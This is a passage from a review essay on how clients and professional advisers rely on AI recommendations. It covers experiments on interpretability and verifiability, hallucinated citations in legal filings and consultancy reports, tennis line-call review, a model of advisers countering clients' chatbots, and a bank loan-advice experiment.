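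Learning the right answers may have helped for a reason unrelated to the algorithm, since the true number of dots in one picture was a useful starting point for guessing the next. Another 302 participants, who received both kinds of help, provide better evidence that people can learn when to rely on an algorithm. In half of their pictures the dots were spread evenly, which made the algorithm accurate, and they followed it more closely for these. A banker could get similar practice if her bank told her how each loan turned out.

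People who can't judge an algorithm may overvalue it. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice* (Hanaki, Mao and colleagues, 2026), participants could buy stock-price forecasts from an algorithm, financial experts or other participants. They were willing to pay most for the algorithm's forecasts and relied on them as heavily as on the experts', although the algorithm was no more accurate than the other sources. These participants got the forecasts directly, not through an adviser, but a client who pays extra for "AI-powered" advice could make the same mistake.

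### Whether it helps to see how a model works

Researchers have also tested what happens when people can see a model's complete workings. The best-known study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. The model added up amounts for either two or eight features of the flat, including $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot in the New York version. Some participants saw these amounts, while others saw only the final price. Everyone saw the same price for the same flat, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

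People who could see how the two-feature model worked were best at predicting its prices. But they did not follow it more closely than people who saw only the eight-feature model's final price, even though following either model more closely would have made them more accurate.

The researchers also invented a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's price, making it far too high. People who could see that the model added $350,000 per bathroom should have spotted the mistake more easily, but they corrected it less than people who couldn't.

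Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the figures distracted people from the flat's odd layout. Two of their results support this. In the third experiment, participants estimated the price of every flat before they learned about the model, and those who then saw its workings corrected the mistake about as well as the others. In the fourth, participants who saw the workings again did worse than the others, unless a message warned them that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms.

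An adviser who reads a screen full of reasons might overlook an unusual fact in the same way, though this is an inference, because these participants were members of the public who were not advising anyone. A client may be well placed to notice the problem, since he knows his own circumstances. For instance, a patient might see that his record leaves out a medicine he takes. To catch that mistake, he needs to know which facts the model used, but not how it weighed them.

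Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, studied people in a position closer to the client's. They asked 199 members of the public to work out how an algorithm decided on applications to a master's programme. A comparison group saw only a list of the factors the algorithm considered. The others used one of four displays, which differed in whether they showed how the factors added up to a decision and whether people could change an applicant's details and see how this affected the decision.

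Everyone then answered 12 questions about the algorithm, and the comparison group got 4.6 right on average. Across the four displays, being able to change the details added about two correct answers, and seeing the algorithm's workings added about one. People who could do both averaged 7.5 correct answers but took seven minutes longer than the comparison group. The gain from the displays did not depend on education or technical knowledge.

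Trust in the algorithm was about the same in all five groups. Some people disliked having a machine make the decision, however well they understood it. Cheng and colleagues measured trust by questionnaire and did not ask participants to rely on the algorithm. Their experiment therefore shows that ordinary people can learn how a simple algorithm works, but not that they would rely on it better as a result. Being able to change the details could still help a client. For example, a borrower whom a bank had turned down could find out whether it would have approved a smaller loan.

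Newer experiments with language models give little more reason to expect explanations to improve reliance. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide an imaginary pension balance among 11 investment products. Participants then saw either a cautious or an aggressive AI recommendation and could change their choices. Half of them also read a short explanation of the recommendation. About 37 per cent of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios, and the explanation did not detectably change this figure. The explanation described how the recommended portfolio balanced higher returns with stability, which gave participants a reason for the advice but no way to test it.

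### Making the answer easier to check

To account for results like these, Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps a person verify the model's answer. Knowing how the model reached the answer is not enough. If an AI system claims to have solved a maze, a line showing the route is a good explanation because anyone can follow it and check whether it crosses a wall. But a list of the features that most influenced a loan rating does not let anyone confirm that the borrower will repay.

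Their argument is about whether explanations help people decide correctly, but a client may want an explanation for other reasons. For example, it could show that a lender's model penalised him for his postcode, which would matter to him even if the prediction was accurate.

People also have to find the check worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. The researchers varied the difficulty of the mazes, the difficulty of using the explanations, and the money at stake. All three affected how often people accepted wrong answers. The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, and that explanations reduce overreliance when they make checking much easier than solving the problem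 unaided.

A client can make the same calculation. In the earlier worked example, the adviser passes on a model's answer, which is right 80 per cent of the time, while her own opinion is right 70 per cent of the time. Suppose a repaid loan earns the client £100 and a default costs him £200. If he funds every loan she recommends, he gains an average of £40 per recommendation. If he first finds out whether she agrees with the model, and funds only the loans on which she does, he gains £44. (These figures are the author's calculations.) Finding out is worth £4 per recommendation, which justifies taking a minute to ask her but not spending an evening on the file to learn the same thing.

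Breaking an answer into smaller claims can make it easier to check, but it also creates more work. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who checked facts with an AI system's help. For example, the system split a statement about a trade agreement into three claims: the agreement is a treaty, it extends the trading system to services, and every World Trade Organization member has joined it. Participants could compare each claim with supporting documents.

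Checking the claims separately did not make people more accurate overall than seeing the system's answer all at once. It helped when the system's advice was misleading, but it also made people rely on the system less in general, which may have led them to reject some good advice. Participants did worse when they were asked to judge how useful each document was, perhaps because the extra work overloaded them. These results suggest that an adviser might point the client to the one or two facts the recommendation depends on, rather than pass on everything the model produced, though the experiments described here did not test this.

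### Asking another AI

A client who can't check the reasoning can now easily ask a chatbot for a second opinion. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, interviewed 48 adults in China who had used AI to interpret symptoms or seek health advice, and surveyed another 546 who had also seen a health professional. Most interviewees said AI had maintained or strengthened their trust in doctors. They often treated agreement between the AI system and the doctor as independent confirmation. For example, one patient with stomach pain feared having a virus that was in the news. The AI system and the doctor both gave diet as a more likely cause, and the patient trusted the doctor more as a result.

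That confidence is justified only if the two opinions are separate. If the adviser has simply passed on a model's answer, asking the same model again adds nothing, as the earlier worked example showed. Even if the doctor hasn't used AI, both opinions may depend on the patient's own account of the symptoms. Ding and Wang's participants said that AI helped them organise that account and prepare questions before an appointment. A patient who has just read a chatbot's diagnosis may stress the symptoms that fit it, which could lead the doctor to the same diagnosis. Ding and Wang did not observe any appointments, so their study doesn't show whether this happens.

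In the survey, people who reported more agreement between AI and their doctors tended to trust doctors more, as did people who said AI had helped them understand their doctors' reasoning. But the researchers asked about experiences in general, so the AI consultation and the appointment may have concerned different illnesses. The survey also can't show that agreement caused the trust, because people who already trust doctors may be more likely to notice or remember agreement.

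Disagreement between an AI system and a doctor is also hard to interpret. One participant had a radiating pain, and an AI system listed shingles as a possible cause. There was no rash, so the first doctor recommended a breast examination as well. A second doctor confirmed that shingles can cause such pain, and nobody found anything wrong with the breast. The participant lost trust in the first doctor. But a doctor can be right to check for a serious illness that a patient turns out not to have, so the result alone does not show that the first doctor's advice was poor.

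Two AI systems can also give different advice without either being clearly wrong. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, two versions of GPT-4 received the same information, but one gave a cautious pension recommendation and the other an aggressive one. People who received the aggressive recommendation ended up with riskier portfolios and higher expected returns, but the researchers detected no difference in return relative to risk. A client who asks a second model and gets different advice may have learned only that the answer depends on how much risk he is willing to take, which his adviser can help him decide whichever model she uses.

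A chatbot can also help by suggesting a question to ask. One of Ding and Wang's participants had recurrent gum disease, and an AI system suggested rinsing the affected area instead of removing a tooth. The dentist recommended removal, but the patient was afraid of it and asked whether they could try rinsing first. The dentist agreed that rinsing could provide relief and rinsed the area. The dentist could judge the suggestion, so the patient did not have to decide whether the AI system was right.

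Evidence from before chatbots suggests that diagnosing their own problems may not help clients much. Erlei cites a 2023 field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter. Consumers' outcomes did not improve when they had the chance to diagnose their own problems, but did improve when they had online ratings of the experts. Ratings combine many clients' experiences, so they give a new client some of the information about outcomes that he can't collect himself.

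Many of the patients Ding and Wang interviewed did not tell their doctors that they had used AI, because they feared it would look like distrust. Those who did generally said the doctor responded well and explained more. If the patient hides his use of AI and the doctor doesn't mention hers, neither can tell whether they agree because they used the same model. The patient can find out more by asking which AI system the doctor used, if any, and what she found when she examined him that he could not have told a chatbot.

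## How the prospect of being checked changes the adviser

A client who checks a recommendation may save himself from one bad decision. If his adviser expects the check, she may also take more care beforehand, which would help even the clients who never look anything up. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A client who can check will catch some of the adviser's errors.
2. Being caught costs her something.
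3. She foresees this when she prepares her advice.
4. She therefore examines the model's recommendation more carefully, and gets better at following it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

This is a form of accountability in which the client does the checking, possibly before he acts. Any of the premises can be false, and even if they are all true, the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, because an adviser can avoid being caught without becoming more accurate.

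A literature search found no direct test, which would be an experiment that gave some clients a way to check their advisers and measured how those advisers then relied on a model. The available evidence comes from court filings, consultants' reports, tennis umpires and workers whose use of AI an evaluator could see, and each covers only part of the question.

### Whether anyone catches the errors

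In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report reviewing the computer systems behind automated penalties for welfare recipients. It had agreed to pay the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000 for the report. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* describes how Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited a book he had never heard of by a professor at his own university. The book did not exist. Rudge found up to 20 errors in the 237 pages, including an invented quotation from a federal judge. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used GPT-4o, according to TechRadar's *Deloitte forced to refund Aussie government after admitting it used AI*.

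The department, as the client, could have looked up any of the references. It published the report with the errors in it, and an outsider who happened to know the field found them.

Deloitte later gave Western Australia a finished report with some errors that anyone could have caught without specialist knowledge. The state paid A$166,000 for the study, which considered whether to merge three universities. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*, relaying The Guardian, describes one scenario in which the report listed costs of $514 million and $145 million but gave the total as $399 million. The correct sum is $659 million.

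Infobae's *Las cuatro grandes consultoras cobran por enseñar a usar la IA* (2026) recounts that outsiders also found invented references in reports from EY, KPMG and PwC. GPTZero judged more than 70 per cent of the 27 citations in EY's report to be made up or wrong, according to Information Age's *EY retracts cyber report littered with AI errors*. GPTZero is a company that detects AI-written text, so it has a commercial reason to look for such errors, but most clients have nobody like that checking their adviser's letters.

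Even a little effort can deter people from getting a second recommendation. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people make forecasts with advice from one AI system. In some rounds, they could get a second system's recommendation by typing a code within ten seconds. They got it in 51 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters, but in only 30 per cent when it had ten. Some of those who didn't get it had tried but run out of time. Everyone got the shorter codes first, so boredom may explain part of the drop. Twenty people didn't get the second recommendation in any of the ten rounds that required a code.

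Court filings get much closer scrutiny. The opposing lawyer gains by finding a false citation, and both she and the judge can look up a case in minutes. An error is therefore most likely to be caught in court, though usually not by the client.

### What being caught costs

In a New York trademark dispute, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, Judge Failla found that 14 of the 60 cases in one of the defence lawyer's briefs did not exist. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) reports that the lawyer found cases through an internet search and put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the problem.

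Other courts have been harsher or much milder. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an order for more than $55,000 in fees and a recommendation that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* (Keckley, 2026) reports that three lawyers in Delaware broke the rules of professional conduct with the same brief, but the judge fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third had taken responsibility for the errors but said he received the filing at the last minute.

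According to Infobae, Deloitte returned A$98,000 of its A$440,000 fee, so it kept 78 per cent. Western Australia went further, demanding the whole fee back and suspending the firm from most state government contracts for three months, according to HeadTopics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*.

So being caught does harm advisers, sometimes badly, but it can harm their clients more. A lawyer can remove a false citation if his client spots it in a draft, but if the judge spots it, the client may lose his case.

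### Whether advisers see it coming

Lawyers have had public warning about invented citations since June 2023, when a New York judge ruled in Mata v. Avianca on a brief with cases fabricated by ChatGPT. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such citations. It held an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026).

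Many of these involve people representing themselves. Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) counts only the American decisions that involve a lawyer:

| Year | US decisions involving a lawyer |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 14 |
| 2025 | 207 |
| 2026, to early October | 361 |

Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, notes that the problem persists despite court orders on AI use, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The threat of punishment may still have an effect, because the total number of recorded errors could have risen even if each lawyer had become more careful. The counts cover only errors that courts caught and wrote about, and they leave out how many filings lawyers used AI for. That number has surely grown. Among Texas attorneys, for instance, AI use roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026. Judges and opponents have also learned what to look for.

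It is harder to explain why some lawyers repeat the error after a court has caught them. When the judge demanded an explanation, the Flycatcher lawyer submitted a document that contained a false citation, then proposed another brief with one more. In a second New York case, the plaintiff's side kept filing motions that cited invented cases after the court had imposed a financial penalty and restricted further filings. According to National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out*, even its response to the request for further sanctions cited invented cases. Its lawyer had let other people use his login to file papers he had neither written nor reviewed. These cases are extreme, and the records don't show the lawyers whom the threat of a penalty did make careful. But they show that a penalty has no effect on the advice if the person who would pay it never looks at the work.

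An adviser may also expect to be checked but overestimate how well her precautions work. The Flycatcher lawyer may have thought three rounds of AI review were thorough. A lawyer who switches from a general chatbot to a specialist research tool may feel safe too, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found invented or wrong material in 17 to 33 per cent of such tools' answers.

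### When a client's checks make the adviser less careful

An adviser who expects the client to catch mistakes might leave the checking to him. Whether she has reason to do so depends on what an error costs her if he catches it, compared with what it costs her if he doesn't:

value of checking = chance of an error × (chance he catches it × cost to her if caught + chance he misses it × cost to her if missed)

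Suppose the model is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, a check costs the adviser £5 in time and finds every error, and an error that the client misses eventually costs her £100 in complaints. The author's calculations give the value of a check to her:

| Chance that the client catches an error | If a caught error costs her £20 | If a caught error costs her £200 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | £10 | £10 |
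| 50 per cent | £6 | £15 |
| 80 per cent | £3.60 | £18 |

The £20 might be the cost of an apology and a corrected letter. At that cost, if the client catches 80 per cent of errors, the adviser's £5 check is no longer worthwhile. If she stops checking, two wrong recommendations in every 100 will get past both of them, compared with none when she checked and the client didn't. The £200 might be the cost of losing the client's business, in which case his checking gives her more reason to check as well.

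A client's checks make an adviser more careful only if an error he catches is worse for her than one he misses. That is probably true of much financial advice, because a client who cannot tell bad advice from bad luck may never blame her for an error he misses. It may not be true of a lawyer preparing a court filing. If her client spots a false citation in the draft, she can correct it before the judge sees it, so she has some reason to leave the checking to him.

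Professional tennis offers some evidence on whether people take less care when someone else can correct them. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge a line call and have it reviewed by Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 mm. The crowd saw the review on a screen. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) compared officials' initial calls in 109 matches without this review and 589 matches with it. For balls that landed within 100 mm of a line, the rate of wrong calls was 1.1 percentage points lower in matches with review. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that officials had become less careful. Based on the formula, one possible reason is that officials were overruled in public when a review caught their error.

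### Avoiding the errors that are awkward to correct

The officials changed which mistakes they made when their calls could be reviewed. When a ball landed up to 20 mm outside the line, they wrongly called it "in" about 25 per cent of the time without review, and 8.6 percentage points more often with it. When a ball landed up to 20 mm inside the line, they wrongly called it "out" 4.1 percentage points less often with review.

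Almog and colleagues trace this to what happens after a successful challenge. Officials seem to have avoided wrongly calling balls out because correcting that mistake can lead to an argument. Overturning an "in" call normally settles the point, but a wrong "out" call has already stopped the rally. The umpire then has to decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision as well.

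The officials leaned away from mistaken "out" calls even though these were less likely to be exposed. Challenges overturned 34 per cent of the mistaken "in" calls near the line but only 22 per cent of the mistaken "out" calls. The officials seem to have cared more about how awkward a correction would be than about how likely it was.

The comparison isn't a randomised experiment, and nearly all the matches without review came earlier. Among tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about 30 per cent smaller and no longer statistically clear. The officials saw no recommendation before making their calls, so the study is about how careful they were and which errors they chose to risk, rather than reliance on a model.

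An adviser could respond in the same way to a client who checks his advice. A bank customer will find out if a loan he funded defaults, but he will probably never hear what became of a loan he turned down. A banker who worries only about mistakes the customer can see will advise against too many loans, and will follow the model more readily when it recommends against lending than when it recommends lending.

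Whether the shift is bad for the client depends on how much each kind of error harms him. Almog and colleagues calculate that the change in tennis officials' behaviour made review more valuable if both kinds of uncorrected mistake were equally harmful, but less valuable if a mistaken "in" call was more than about four times as harmful as a mistaken "out" call.

The same pressure can push an adviser towards advice that is easy to justify. Suppose a lawyer has two arguments for her client. The stronger one depends on her reading of how a particular judge thinks, while the weaker one has three precedents the client can look up. If she fears his questions, she may lead with the precedents. She may also spend her time confirming that each case exists instead of checking whether the model was right to recommend going to court.

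Accurate references make a report easier to defend, but they don't show that its advice is sound. Deloitte corrected the references in its Australian welfare report, and the department said that the recommendations had not changed. Rudge argued that nobody could trust recommendations that rested on such a flawed foundation.

An adviser is likely to put her effort into whatever the client can check. This improves how she relies on the model if the part the client can check largely determines whether the advice is right. The prospect of being checked gives her a reason to get the tax right if the client can test the calculation line by line, but if the client can test only the references, it only gives her a reason to get those right.

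### Hiding the model and copying it

Clients may also be able to see how an adviser used a model, and experiments suggest that this can make the adviser less likely to follow good advice. In the field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online platform sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. They switched from their first answer to the AI's in 30.5 per cent of cases when an evaluator could not see how much they relied on the AI, compared with 26.2 per cent when the evaluator could see this, and they performed worse when it was visible.

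The workers could have made up for relying less on the AI by trying harder on their first answers or choosing better when to switch, but on balance they did worse. They may have been protecting their income, since future employers on the platform would see feedback about them. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) removed that motive by paying participants only for accuracy in classifying images over 50 rounds. Participants who were made conscious of how they looked to others still relied on the AI less and did worse.

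Skilled advisers may have the most reason to hide their reliance on a decision aid. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* describes high-ability experts who avoided an aid, knowing that clients would see whether they had bought it. Used correctly, it would have raised their chance of a right diagnosis from 75 to 90 per cent. They were no less willing than other experts to pay to improve their own skills, or to buy the aid when they would not meet the same clients again.

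None of these people were professional advisers passing on a recommendation, but the results are evidence against the objection that an adviser who expects a check will simply copy the model. Whether she copies it depends on what the client can see. If he sees only that she used AI, following it may look like a lack of skill. If he can also see the model's recommendation, she has to explain any departure from it, which she can avoid by copying.

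In earlier experiments, jurors judged a doctor more kindly for following an AI system than for overriding it, which gives advisers one reason to copy the AI's recommendations. Clients' reactions may give them another. Penn State's *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* describes an experiment in which a chatbot played a human doctor who consulted an AI system for a second opinion. The experiment found that the second opinion could affect how credible the doctor seemed.

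### Answering the client's chatbot in advance

An adviser who expects a client to ask a chatbot has yet another option. She can work out what it will probably tell him, often by asking it herself, and adjust her own advice to cancel its influence. Liu and Sinchaisri describe this mathematically for advice in the form of a number. They use these quantities:

- **μ₀** is the client's first estimate.
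- **S_A** is the adviser's recommendation, and **S_P** is the recommendation of the client's personal AI.
- **r** is the adviser's target, the estimate she wants him to end up with.
- **p** is the chance that he consults the personal AI.
- **r_A** and **r_P** are how precise he thinks the adviser and the AI are, compared with his own first estimate. A value of one means equally precise.
- **t** is the AI's influence relative to everything else, or r_P ÷ (1 + r_A).

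The client takes a weighted average of what he has heard:

estimate without the AI = (μ₀ + r_A × S_A) ÷ (1 + r_A)

estimate with the AI = (μ₀ + r_A × S_A + r_P × S_P) ÷ (1 + r_A + r_P)

The adviser has to choose one recommendation before she knows whether he will consult the AI. She wants his final estimate to be as close as possible to her target, and counts large misses more heavily by squaring them. Her best recommendation is then:

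S_A = r + (r − μ₀) ÷ r_A + Δ × (r − S_P)

She starts from her target, corrects for the client's first estimate, and then moves away from the AI's recommendation. The strength of this last adjustment is:

Δ = (1 + 1/r_A) × pt ÷ [(1 − p)(1 + t)² + p]

Suppose a banker believes that a loan has a 40 per cent chance of default, and her customer's first guess is 35. The chatbot's estimate is 20, and there is a 60 per cent chance that he will ask it. He trusts the banker, the chatbot and himself equally, so r_A and r_P are both one and t is one-half. Δ comes to 0.4, and her best recommendation is 40 + 5 + 0.4 × 20, or 53 per cent. The author's calculations compare it with telling him what she believes:

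| What the banker tells him | His estimate if he doesn't ask the chatbot | His estimate if he does |
|---|---|---|
| 40 per cent | 37.5 per cent | 31.7 per cent |
| 53 per cent | 44 per cent | 36 per cent |

Under the rule in the earlier examples, the customer should lend only if the chance of default is at most one-third. If the banker tells him 40 per cent and he asks the chatbot, he will lend, against her judgement. If she tells him 53 per cent, he won't lend, whether or not he asks the chatbot.

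If the adviser's judgement is right, her exaggeration has protected the customer. But under the theory her target can be anything, including a mistaken estimate or whatever suits the bank. If the chatbot is right and the true chance is 20 per cent, the customer who checked had found the correct answer, and her exaggeration has kept him from using it.

Liu and Sinchaisri prove that the adjustment grows stronger as consultation becomes more likely. The adjustment is greatest when the client trusts the AI moderately, because an adviser has little need to counteract an AI that the client barely trusts and little power to counteract one that the client trusts almost completely.

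The adviser's remaining loss is zero if the client never consults the AI or always does. In the example, a banker who knew the client would ask the chatbot could tell him 65 per cent, and he would end up at exactly 40. Checking every time therefore doesn't protect a client whose adviser knows he will do it. The adviser has difficulty when she doesn't know whether he will check, because no single recommendation suits both cases. In the example, her loss happens to be greatest at the 60 per cent chance of consultation.

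Other versions of the theory make the adviser's position harder. If she can predict only part of the AI's recommendation, she can counteract only that part. If she is reluctant to change her own recommendation, perhaps because she dislikes misstating her opinion or fears a complaint, she will stay closer to what she believes. If the client thinks the AI knows things about him that she doesn't, he will give it more weight and she will lose more influence.

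The theory also assumes that the client never suspects anything. A real client who heard 65 per cent from his banker and 20 per cent from a chatbot might ask why, and an adviser who expected that question would have a reason not to exaggerate. The theory doesn't explain how the adviser forms her own opinion either, so it doesn't show whether a client's checks make her rely on the AI more accurately. It does suggest another reason to copy the AI's recommendation, because when her target equals that recommendation, she has nothing to counteract and the loss disappears.

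The 69-person experiment tested how clients respond to such advice, not whether advisers give it. An "enterprise AI" took the adviser's place, and the researchers calculated its counteracting recommendations from the correct answers, which no real adviser would have. When participants saw both AI recommendations, they gave 37 per cent of the weight to the enterprise AI, 28 per cent to the personal AI and 35 per cent to their own first forecast. Counteracting advice reduced their average error from 30.3 to 24.9, but the results were also consistent with no improvement.

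### Advisers who take offence

The argument from checking also assumes that advisers will work harder if they expect a check. *Offended by the algorithm* (Spassova and Palmeira, 2026) examined how advisers react when they learn that a client has consulted AI, and the results suggest that some will put in less effort.

*Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments with roughly 180 to 300 people each. Only the first used people with real experience of advising. In the other three, members of the public imagined being advisers on travel, finance or nutrition. Everyone read about a client whom they had already advised and who had also consulted either an AI system or another human.

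Monash University's *Revealed* describes an experiment in which participants imagined working for a travel agency and spending an hour helping a client plan a trip to North America. The client then booked it elsewhere, through either another travel agent or an AI travel agent. When the client came back a few months later about a new trip, participants were less willing to spend time with them if the client had booked the first trip through the AI. Both groups had lost the sale, so the lost sale alone can't explain the difference.

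In all four experiments, advisers were less motivated to work with clients who had consulted AI, and the drop was larger than for clients who had consulted another person. The effect remained when the client had used AI only for background information or as a supplement to the adviser. Spassova and Palmeira attribute it to advisers feeling insulted at being compared with AI, which they regarded as far inferior to themselves. Advisers also rated clients who had used AI as less competent and less warm.

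The participants reported how they would feel about an imaginary client, which may not match what they would do for a real one, especially one they had known for years. The experiments measured motivation, not the quality of advice or reliance on a model. The client had already consulted the AI when the adviser found out, so the results show how advisers react to a past check more than how they prepare for a future one. An adviser could resent a client and still double-check his file because she expects him to check it with a chatbot.

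Spassova suggests that clients are better off for now not telling their advisers that they have consulted AI, particularly when the relationship is new. That may spare a client the adviser's resentment, but a check the adviser doesn't suspect cannot make her more careful in advance. She might still take care if she assumed that any client could be checking. Some of the physicians in the American Medical Association's survey may already be close to assuming this, since they thought that most of their patients were probably using AI.

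## How clients judge and follow advisers who use AI

In experiments, advisers resented imaginary clients who had consulted AI. Clients may feel just as strongly about an adviser who consults it, either trusting her more because she has a capable tool or less because she seems to need one. Studies that ask patients about doctors who use AI often find little or no loss of trust. Customers of the German savings bank, who had money at stake, were more likely to follow a banker who had used AI than to follow AI alone. They were about as likely to follow a banker whose use of AI they didn't know about.

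### What the bankers did with the model's ratings

In September 2021, 27 experienced bankers from two branches of the savings bank each assessed ten personal loans, drawn at random from a set of 24, before and after seeing the network's risk rating. To encourage good advice, Yang and colleagues picked one of each banker's recommendations from before the rating and one from after it, and paid €10 for each in which the banker had favoured a loan that the borrower repaid or opposed one that defaulted.

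The network's ratings moved the bankers' own ratings closer to them, from an average of 1.4 steps away to 0.9 on the seven-step risk scale. The researchers did not show the bankers the network's recommendation, which was to invest if the expected return was better than keeping the money. The share of the bankers' 270 recommendations that matched it still rose by 12 percentage points, to 70 per cent. In some of the other 30 per cent, a banker may have rated the risk as the network did and differed only on whether the interest made up for it.

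The bankers' final recommendations were right 3 percentage points less often than the network's, a difference that could easily be chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving bankers the final say did not compromise the quality of the advice, but with so few bankers and loans, they could have missed a small gain or loss.

### What the customers did with the advice

In October and November 2021, research assistants approached customers visiting the two branches. The researchers analysed the decisions of 130 customers, leaving out seven who had given the same answers for every loan. Each customer had €100 to invest or keep for each of the same ten loans. They decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. A lottery would pay at least one customer in ten whatever one of their decisions had earned, so everyone had a reason to choose carefully.

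The researchers randomly divided the customers into three groups:

- **AI alone:** 45 customers received the network's own risk ratings and recommendations.
- **Banker with AI:** 42 customers received the bankers' advice and learned that it came from a banker who had worked with an AI system and had the final say.
- **Banker:** 43 customers received the same advice from the bankers, but heard nothing about AI.

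For each loan, the customers received the bankers' most common answer but thought it came from one banker. A single banker would sometimes have given a more unusual opinion, so the experiment probably made the bankers look more consistent than they were.

The network and the bankers gave identical advice on four of the ten loans, and all of it turned out to be right. For these loans, customers' final decisions matched the advice 79 per cent of the time if it came from a banker with AI, and 68 per cent if it came from AI alone. Across all ten loans, Yang and colleagues adjusted for differences in the advice and in customers' first decisions, and estimated that the banker's involvement raised the share of decisions that followed the advice by 15.5 percentage points. The increase was 21 points for loans with high risk ratings and 9 points for the others, though the 9-point increase could be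 due to chance.

The two groups with a banker received exactly the same advice, so comparing them shows the effect of disclosure. Customers who knew that the banker had used AI followed her advice 5 points less often, but this difference could be due to chance. By the author's calculation from the published standard error, the true effect could be anything from a 13-point fall to a 2-point rise. The experiment found no clear evidence that telling customers about the AI made them less likely to follow the advice, but it was too small to rule out a moderate reduction.

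The researchers also told customers in both banker groups that the banker's commission gave her no incentive to mislead them. They told customers advised by AI alone about its accuracy and training data, but gave them no similar assurance about whose interests it served. Some of the 15.5-point difference may therefore be a response to that assurance rather than to the banker.

### Whether the customers were better off

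Yang and colleagues report that final payoffs were 45 per cent higher for customers advised by a banker with AI than for those advised by AI alone, with the gain coming from the riskier loans. They analysed the logarithm of the payoff, which counts losing the whole €100 more than five times as heavily as missing the chance to turn €100 into €231, the best return on offer. The 45 per cent therefore probably reflects how often customers lost everything, and does not necessarily mean that they earned 45 per cent more in euros.

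The averages in euros are less impressive. In this table, the figures for the customers' own decisions come from Yang and colleagues and combine all three groups. The author calculated the others from the terms and outcomes of the ten loans.

| How someone decides | Average value of each €100 |
|---|---|
| Customers before they heard any advice | €115 |
| Customers after they heard the advice | €111 |
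| Invests in every loan | €112 |
| Follows the bankers' advice every time | €111 |
| Follows the network's advice every time | €107 |
| Never invests | €100 |

The bankers and the network each gave the right advice on seven of the ten loans, but one of their shared mistakes was expensive. Both advised against a business loan to a self-employed borrower at 18.25 per cent interest over five years. The borrower repaid it, and a €100 investor would have received €231. Because of mistakes like this, a client can follow advice that is right 70 per cent of the time and end up no richer than if he had ignored it. With only ten loans, a single such result can decide the comparison, so the table does not show that the advice was bad in general.

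### Why a banker's involvement persuades people

In the summer of 2024, Yang and colleagues repeated the customers' part of the experiment online with German-speaking participants and analysed responses from 87 of them. This time everyone received identical advice on the ten loans and read that it was right about 70 per cent of the time. Some thought the advice came from an AI system, and others thought it came from a bank adviser who had access to one. The descriptions no longer mentioned commission.

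Participants followed the adviser with AI in 71 per cent of decisions and the AI alone in 65 per cent. After adjustments, the difference was 7 percentage points, about half the effect at the bank. Both estimates are imprecise, so the true effects may be the same, but the smaller figure is consistent with the promise about commission having played a part.

The result does not seem to depend on people expecting a banker to catch the AI system's mistakes. Beforehand, participants estimated how often each kind of adviser would be right. They expected AI to be right about 70 per cent of the time and bankers working alone to be right less often. Adjusting for their expectations of AI and of a banker with AI made almost no difference to the result. The bank experiment supports this, since customers did not follow a banker with AI any more than a banker who apparently had none.

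Yang and colleagues instead attribute the effect to emotional trust, the feeling of comfort or security in relying on someone. Among participants who were unsure of their first decisions, those advised by a banker with AI reported more emotional trust than those advised by AI alone. People who felt more emotional trust also followed the advice more often. The researchers estimate that a banker's involvement, by increasing emotional trust, raised the rate at which unsure participants followed the advice by 4 percentage points. They found no clear effect through emotional trust among confident participants.

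This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Participants answered the questions about emotional trust after making their decisions, so some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had already chosen to follow her. The main alternative is trust in the adviser's competence, but answers to the three questions about it were so inconsistent that the researchers dropped one question. A better measure might have shown that trust in her competence mattered as well.

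### When following more closely does harm

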